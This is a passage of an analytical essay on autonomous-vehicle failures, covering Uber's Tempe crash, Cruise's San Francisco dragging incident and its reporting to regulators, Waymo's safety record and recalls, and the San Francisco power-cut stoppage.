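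Volvo's emergency braking might have provided the second. Uber's software switched that system off whenever the software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran those simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, which favours its product. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

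### The person behind the wheel

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input in the 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. On this evidence, Vasquez could have prevented Herzberg's death or at least reduced the force of the collision.

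Relying on an operator to catch the car's failures was questionable. People monitor automation badly, and they get worse as failures become rarer, according to research the NTSB cites. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. An operator in that position spends nearly all of the time watching a car that needs no help, and has only a few seconds to notice when it does.

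Uber had also made its operators less likely to stay attentive. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. Although Uber rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing its operators, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against phones in under a year. Managers should have seen from this that relying on one person and a phone ban was a weak safeguard.

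The software relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency. It delayed braking for one second, partly to give her time to take over, but did not tell her it was doing so. The alert sounded only after that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human to use it. Having an operator who could override the car had weakened its automatic protection, because Uber could tolerate a car that did not brake if somebody was supposed to brake for it.

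### San Francisco: a frontal collision classed as a side impact

Cruise's car, a modified Chevrolet Bolt, had no human operator on board. It set off from a green light at Market Street at 9:29 p.m., with a Nissan in the lane to its left. A woman had entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled.

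| Seconds from the Cruise car's contact | What happened | What the software inferred or commanded |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph | Tracks both, but predicts that neither will enter its lane |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | No braking yet |
| −0.25 | The car is travelling at 19.1 mph | Detects something in the way, brakes and steers slightly right |
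| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Continues braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second | Selects a pullover |
| 1.83 | The car moves off with her underneath | Drives forward, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | One wheel is turning differently from the others | Registers a fault and commands an immediate stop |
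| 8.8 | The car stops for good | Remains stopped |

Exponent calculated that to avoid hitting her, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, the moment she landed in the lane. No human or computer could have reacted instantly, so braking in time would have required the software to predict that she might be thrown sideways. The software compared her predicted path and the Nissan's with the car's own route, but did not check whether she and the Nissan might collide. Exponent thinks an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too.

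The car's response to the collision is much harder to excuse. It registered an impact and used the latest tracking data to locate the woman. Just before impact, its lidars had detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. For a side impact, it was programmed to make an "outermost lane stop", a move to the edge of the road, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

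The car would not have moved without a second error. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

The car stopped because her body interfered with a wheel and the software registered a fault, not because the software recognised a person. According to Quinn Emanuel, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it could otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet while looking for a safe place to stop.

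### When pulling over is the dangerous choice

Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, away from traffic. This makes sense after a burst tyre, or after a scrape between two cars whose drivers can both be seen. The mistake was to treat the car's brief stop as a step towards safety, because the woman underneath was safest while the car stayed still.

Suppose p is the probability that somebody is under the car, D the harm of driving on over them and B the cost of blocking a lane until someone can check. Moving is then worthwhile only if

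p·D < B, or p < B/D.

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the probability of dragging someone is below one in 10,000. The ratio is debatable, and a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, but no plausible ratio justifies driving off after hitting something the size of a person and losing track of it.

Cruise's collision response already treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, so the software could apply this rule without recognising the woman. In effect, it treated the collision as one with such a person, but drove on because it had her location wrong. In Tempe, by contrast, the changing labels caused the failure. Better classification would not have prevented the pullover, according to Exponent, but a rule against moving without evidence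 that the space beneath the car was empty would have.

Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data, so there is reason to be cautious about its view that humans would also have hit the woman. It had less reason to favour its other conclusion, that an attentive driver would have known about the impact and would not have continued "without further investigating the situation".

### Where a person could have said no

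In Tempe, an attentive operator could have braked several seconds before impact, while the software was still predicting that Herzberg would stand still. In San Francisco, nobody in the car or elsewhere could have intervened usefully until after contact, when the car had stopped.

The car moved again 1.83 seconds after the contact, too soon for a remote person to respond. Cruise's remote assistants received a recording within seconds. Notes from interviews with two of them suggest that one saw and heard the bumps and the other saw the car already pulling over, though Quinn Emanuel could not verify either account. A remote assistant with a stop command might have shortened the seven seconds of dragging, but could hardly have kept it from starting.

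The same assistant could have prevented it if the car had waited. Software that only gives advice leaves people time to decide by default, but a car that acts on its own has to be designed to do so. Waiting would have meant a few minutes' delay at a junction, during which somebody could have checked the side camera or asked a passer-by to look under the car.

Other Cruise cars ran the same collision software, and on the afternoon after the crash, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The crash was rare, but a good average record is a weak reason to leave a known and severe fault in every car.

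### What Cruise told its regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a Cruise engineer posted in an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. By morning, more than 100 employees knew. The company then briefed several government bodies. It planned to play a 45-second video showing everything and answer any questions, assuming the video needed no explanation. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging unprompted.

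What officials learned therefore depended on the connection and on what they thought to ask:

| Recipient, October 3 | What they saw or read |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), morning meeting | An interrupted video, with the full file following at 1:40 p.m. |
| California DMV, late morning | Disputed: most Cruise staff say the full video, the DMV says it ended at the first stop |
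| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials, afternoon | The full video, after which they asked about the second movement and Cruise confirmed it |
| NHTSA, first written report | No mention of the dragging |
| Journalists | A shorter video, and a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" |

NHTSA's form explicitly called for details of what happened after the crash, but Cruise's first report left out the dragging. The paralegal who wrote the report did not know about it, and the lawyers who reviewed the report added nothing. The ten-day report also left it out. Cruise included the dragging only in its 30-day report, after General Motors pressed for it. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the danger to pedestrians and the failure to disclose.

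Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some doubt, because the firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and its report includes second-hand accounts of an employee saying after the DMV meeting that "we dodged a bullet". *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm's clients included General Motors and that the report does not cover that company's internal discussions.

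Luu, who summarised the report, thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been, and sees a clash between the culture of those companies and that of safety-critical industries. Luu may well be right about technology companies, but this is a poor defence for a company that runs cars on public roads. A regulator who doesn't know that a car moved off with someone underneath cannot decide whether the company's other cars should keep driving.

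### Who paid, and for what

The legal consequences in Tempe fell mostly on the operator. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. It closed its testing operation in Arizona and later sold its self-driving division.

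The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's light regulation, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed.

After the San Francisco crash, the company bore the consequences. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that General Motors, which had largely let Cruise run itself, replaced nearly all of Cruise's management. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. It reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the driverless taxi business in December 2024.

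Cruise also paid three penalties in 2024: $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine. In the agreement that imposed the criminal fine, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission goes well beyond the "mistakes in judgement" its own lawyers had described.

All three penalties were for what Cruise had told officials or left out, not for the decision to let a car move after hitting a person. The suspension and the recall did address that design, and losing its permits probably cost Cruise far more than the $2.1 million in fines. But a company could still wrongly conclude that it needs a better reporting department more than a better fallback manoeuvre.

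### Does the nearest person take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples to protect its occupants. Elish argues that when such a system fails, the nearest human can take the blame even if they had little control, which protects the system and its maker. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

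Tempe fits this closely. The only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat, although managers had removed the second operator and engineers had disabled two kinds of automatic braking. Vasquez was not blameless, since she broke a clear rule and had time to prevent the crash, but her fault does not account for Uber's. A conscientious operator would probably have saved Herzberg that night. Over thousands of hours, though, some operator would have looked away at the wrong moment, and the car would have been no better equipped to avoid a crash.

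The San Francisco crash is a poor fit. The car had no operator, and the blame did not settle on a remote assistant. The paralegal who wrote the incomplete report would have been an easy person to blame, but Quinn Emanuel criticised the lawyers and executives who had left the task to him. Removing the human from the car seems to have made it harder for the company to blame anyone else except the Nissan's driver, whom it blamed repeatedly and with some justification.

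### Is there nobody to hold responsible?

Andreas Matthias raises nearly the opposite worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. A machine that learns changes its behaviour in ways its makers did not specify and may be unable to predict. So nobody has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them, and blaming the maker would be unjust.

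The argument is valid if one accepts its standard of control, but these crashes are weak examples of it. Learned components probably contributed to the unstable labels in Tempe, and Cruise used a trained network to predict people's movements. However, the decisive steps were discarding past positions, capping the brakes and pulling over after a side impact, which were all design choices that engineers could read and change. Nobody could have predicted which label the system would give Herzberg 2.6 seconds before impact, but anyone building such a system could predict that some labels would be wrong and plan for it.

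Deborah Johnson gives a broader reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on the practices people set up around a technology, not on the technology alone. On this view, a company that chooses to release a machine it cannot fully predict remains answerable for that choice. This seems the best account of both crashes. It would also apply to an end-to-end network in which no engineer can find the faulty rule, because the developer still decides how much testing is enough, what the safety filter does and where the car may drive.

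Responsibility for the Tempe crash is still hard to assign, though for reasons that have little to do with learning. Many people made the choices involved, and most of those choices had a sensible reason. Suppressing the brakes reduced false alarms, switching off Volvo's system avoided interference, and a new tablet made a second operator seem unnecessary. Together these choices left one distracted person as the last safeguard. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, so nobody had the sole job of considering their combined effect. Holding the company responsible addresses this problem better than looking for one guilty engineer, but the prosecutor's decision shows that a company can be answerable in principle and never face a criminal court.

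### What would count as human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control of a system that no person is directly steering. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second is that the behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses the system and who understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

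By this standard, a person in the driver's seat is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Uber car had a trained operator and still did not respond to somebody walking across the road. Cruise's car failed the tracking condition in a stranger way. Pulling over was meant to prevent further harm, but the car kept doing it even when doing so was causing that harm.

The theory's weakness is that any crash can be described afterwards as a failure of tracking. It is more useful when developers turn it into requirements they can check beforehand. Uber could have required that its car never rely on the operator in an emergency without alerting them early enough to act, and that it brake as hard as it could in the meantime. Cruise could have required that, after hitting anything that might be a person, its car stay where it was until a sensor or a human had confirmed that nobody was underneath. Engineers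 could have tested both requirements with a dummy on a closed track.

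## Waymo's driverless taxis, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has now driven far enough without anyone at the wheel for statisticians to compare its cars with human drivers. By November 2026 it was carrying passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than cars with human drivers. But they have also passed stopped school buses, entered floodwater and driven through closed freeway lanes, sometimes after Waymo had installed a fix.

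### What the system learns and what checks it

Waymo describes its design in two technical posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The design centres on a large trained network, the Waymo Foundation Model. A fast part merges camera, lidar and radar readings into objects and their properties. A slower part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes may look clear, but the slower part can signal that the car should turn around. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow to control a car in real time, so they only supply hints. A third part combines both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and produces the car's path.

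Training adjusts all these parts together, as in an end-to-end design. But the network still outputs objects and lane layouts that engineers can inspect and that other software can use to check a proposed path.

The full network is too large to run in a car. Waymo therefore trains large "teacher" versions for driving, simulating traffic and judging how well a car drove, and then trains smaller versions to copy them.

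Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving to train its software. Its driverless miles now far exceed its manual ones, and it trains on recordings of both. The judging network, the Critic, flags poor driving in the recordings. Waymo generates a better response to each event, adds it to the training data, tests the retrained software in simulation and releases it after a safety review. Waymo also trains the software in simulation by reinforcement learning.

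Waymo says a good Critic keeps the driver from "grading its own homework". This is only partly convincing, because the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model tends to overlook lines of traffic cones, the driver may enter a closed lane and the Critic may fail to flag it.

Waymo's software has driven billions of miles in simulation. The important tests are closed-loop, meaning that the simulated scene responds to how the software drives. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a model that also generates the camera and lidar images (Waymo, 2026). A simulation can start from a recording of a real drive and continue with generated images, for example of a vehicle coming the wrong way. Outsiders can't easily judge how realistic these scenes are. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waymo cites internal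 benchmarks, while its competitor Waabi publishes a realism score of 99.7%, measured by its own method. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, wants developers to prove that their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. That seems right, though it would also favor Waabi, which already publishes a score.

A separate program in the car, the validation layer, checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks any path that would violate them or risk a collision. The layer is a safety filter, but it uses trained models itself, so it lacks the kind of proof that a control barrier function can offer. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". That is a good reason to have a validation layer,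 but it also applies to the layer's own models. Waymo's posts don't report how often the layer intervenes, as Guan and colleagues want developers to do, or how often it misses something.

### Fewer injuries per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

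| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the last column follow from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rates as exact. The first row has the widest interval because Waymo had only about three serious crashes, against 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. A fleet that averaged eight or nine over that distance would occasionally have only three, but even nine would be 84% below the human figure. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it has a police report, which it sometimes can't get. If it had missed three serious crashes for this reason, the reduction would still be 90%.

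A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. Waymo takes the human rates from police records and mileage data for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate for "any injury" accordingly. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The other two rows have no such correction, which if anything favours the human drivers. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars.

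A study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. They had 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

The largest part of the improvement comes from intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and they include cases where someone else hit a Waymo from behind, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

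Waymo's own researchers developed the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, presents an earlier version of the comparison covering 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the current crash list and mileage to check the results.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers, rather than Waymo, judged which crashes a person would typically have reported to the police, which took some guesswork. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars. That rate was 68% below the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was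 81% below it. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS mainly criticises the federal data. Companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's, but they cannot show how often cars crash.

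Raw crash counts are even less useful. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to November 19, but Waymo also runs by far the most driverless taxis there. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while a Los Angeles Times analysis in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

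Hawkins, The Verge's transportation editor, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. A crash rate doesn't count cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or stops during a power cut. The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

### Why deaths need so many miles

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, again because it has driven too few miles. Suppose that deaths happen at random at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

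P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

If a certain rate would make a record without deaths less than 5% likely, we can rule that rate out with 95% confidence. The highest rate we can't rule out is the one for which e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers in the United States at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is below one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, it would need roughly 470 million miles.

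Waymo's 271.3 million miles were just short of the first threshold. In late 2025, its cars were adding about 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, the total would have passed 300 million in October 2026. But Waymo's three or so serious crashes may include deaths, since the company counts fatal crashes and other serious crashes in one category. The national rate is a rough benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

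A fleet that averages one death per 100 million miles would have only a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one. A fleet ten times safer would still fail this test about a quarter of the time.

A more serious difficulty is that the software keeps changing. Waymo pools the miles of many releases, which is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but no single release drives close to 300 million miles. The release that made its cars pass school buses was in wide use for about two months and drove perhaps 16 million miles in that time. A release with twice the death rate of human drivers would have a 64–70% chance of driving that far without killing anybody.

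Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the ways people get killed now, but it can't cover mistakes that only a robot would make, because the original crashes involved only human drivers.

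### Five recalls in a year

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. They followed smaller recalls of 444 vehicles in February 2024 and 1,212 in May 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025) reports that the May 2025 recall came after cars hit gates and chains. A software recall doesn't usually take cars off the road, because Waymo owns them all and can update them remotely.

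The first three rows below come from the filings themselves, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The last two come from the account of the November filings in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

| Filing | Failure | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
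| 25E084, December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update, complete on November 17, 2025 |
| 26E026, May 2026 | Driving into water on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 | Limits by weather and place until a final remedy |
| 26E035, June 2026 | Entering freeway work zones | 3,871 | 13 | Software update, complete on June 29, 2026 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving until a final remedy |
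| 26E087, November 2026 | Moving off against an officer's hand signal | 4,488 | 1 crash | Software update, complete in early November 2026 |

In several of these failures, the car detected what mattered but responded wrongly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi on a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The same day, Waymo limited where its cars could drive to keep them away from such roads when flooding was likely. The cars could still respond wrongly to any flood the limits didn't anticipate. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

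On May 8, 2026, a police officer directing traffic signaled a Waymo taxi to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had interpreted the signal correctly, but apparently stopped applying it once the officer was out of view. Waymo's August 2026 post uses police hand signals as its example of what vision-language models are good for. A system that uses such a model to read the signal in each image must also remember the instruction until someone cancels it. Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September, four months after the crash.

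### School buses, before and after the fix

Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software also had a feature that kept its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The two did not conflict until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. Waymo explains in the NHTSA filing that, after this change, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a stopped bus was in the bus's way, and make the car drive on.

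The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations that autumn. In one, a Waymo passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Nobody was hurt. The validation layer is supposed to check every path against traffic laws, and Waymo doesn't explain in its filing why the layer let these violations through.

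Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). But the Austin school district counted at least five school bus violations after Waymo said it had fixed the software (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

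NHTSA is still investigating the cause. The most likely explanation is that the update removed one cause and left others. Waymo dates the first event caused by the August release to September 22, but Atlanta's count goes back to May, so the release can't have caused all the violations. Waymo's engineers also found the fault while looking into "increased rates" of passing buses, which suggests that the cars had sometimes passed buses before.

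The two periods also differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas NHTSA opened its inquiry nearly a year after the fix. If an update halves the weekly number of violations and the period after it is three times as long as the period before, 60% of the violations will still come after it. The November update was not enough, but a majority of violations after it is therefore compatible with a real improvement. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

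The Austin district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, and the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (Wilkins, in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

### Closed lanes and California's freeway ban

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway work zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 five more did so. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where road crews were working. One would expect such clusters from a fleet with shared software.

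Waymo told NHTSA that its taxis entered freeway work zones because the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one of the May rides, said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that the car "sped up" when there were construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance.

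Waymo stopped freeway driving, and in June it updated the software to recognise work zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It began returning to freeways on June 25. Between October 1 and November 6, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times, including by three cars on November 5 on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate so that they would encounter fewer closures. On November 9, three more cars drove through lanes closed off with cones, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports.

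Such limits reduce how often a car meets a closure, but they don't change how it responds to one. They also depend on the operator knowing where the closures will be. A car that relies on a map won't have that information if a crew starts early or moves its cones, or if police close a lane after an accident. It is unclear from the reports whether anything like this happened on November 9. The entries tend to come in clusters, so three in three days don't show that the limits made no difference.

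On November 6, California Highway Patrol vehicles were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to go around them, briefly using the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department had restricted Waymo before, and incidents occurred in November even after Waymo had taken corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

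### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child's injuries were minor, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Waymo says in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a considerably higher speed.

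The claim is plausible. If the car reacted in 0.2 seconds and then braked at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, it would need about 4.7 m in total to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A driver who took 0.75 seconds to react would travel 5.7 m before braking, and so would hit the child at 17 mph. At 6 mph the car had about an eighth of its original kinetic energy.

But the comparison starts when the child comes into view, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. At 10 mph, the same driver with the same reaction time and brakes stops in 4.6 m, just short of the child. Waymo's claim can therefore be correct about the last second even if the car was going too fast for a street with a school and a double-parked SUV. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

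### Safe on average, unreliable in particular places

Waymo's cars have a low injury rate despite repeated failures because their typical mistakes happen in rare situations, where a special rule overrides the usual one. Much of city driving takes place at ordinary intersections, where human drivers cause many crashes by speeding, driving drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo's cars avoid most of those crashes.

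Mistakes in rare situations hardly affect the average injury rate. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally pass a school bus 100 times a year, and one pass in 1,000 injures a child. That would be one injured child every ten years. Waymo's record already includes about 183 injury crashes, so its injury rate would not noticeably change, even though all of those passes are avoidable.

The injury record is a strong reason to let Waymo keep driving on surface streets. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance, and IIHS's results suggest that this is roughly right. The record isn't a reason to let the cars onto freeways, because the comparison doesn't include freeways. Potter remarks that the safety record didn't stop California from tightening the rules, but there is no reason it should have.

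"Imminent hazard" seems a reasonable phrase even though nobody was hurt in these incidents. Waymo's two freeway recalls list only 24 entries between them, all without a collision. By the same reasoning as for deaths, that only rules out a collision risk above about 12% per entry, and even that is optimistic because the entries were clustered. Road workers have little protection from a car at freeway speed once it has passed the cones. California's decision to close the freeways to Waymo and leave the surface streets open seems about right.

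Austin's request is harder to judge because keeping Waymo off the roads for eight hours a day would replace many of its trips with trips by human drivers, who injure more people on average. A narrower limit, such as avoiding streets where school buses are stopping, would replace far fewer trips. Waymo already restricts its cars by time and place to avoid floods.

Showing that a specific failure is fixed takes far fewer miles than showing a low death rate. Waymo's cars would need to pass 3,000 varied lane closures without entering one to show, with 95% confidence, that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could run this test with attentive specialists behind the wheel, who would stop the car before it reached a road crew. In June, Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the update, and by the autumn its cars were driving into closed lanes again.

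## When a whole fleet stops: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

Most of Waymo's recalls concerned cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. The opposite happened on December 20, 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's taxis standing at dark traffic lights, waiting for advice from remote staff. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Neither stoppage caused a known injury.

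### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in uncertain cases, a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it could go, and waited at the intersection for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its service was new.

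The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the city's reply in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and text messages in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cope well for hours |
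| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
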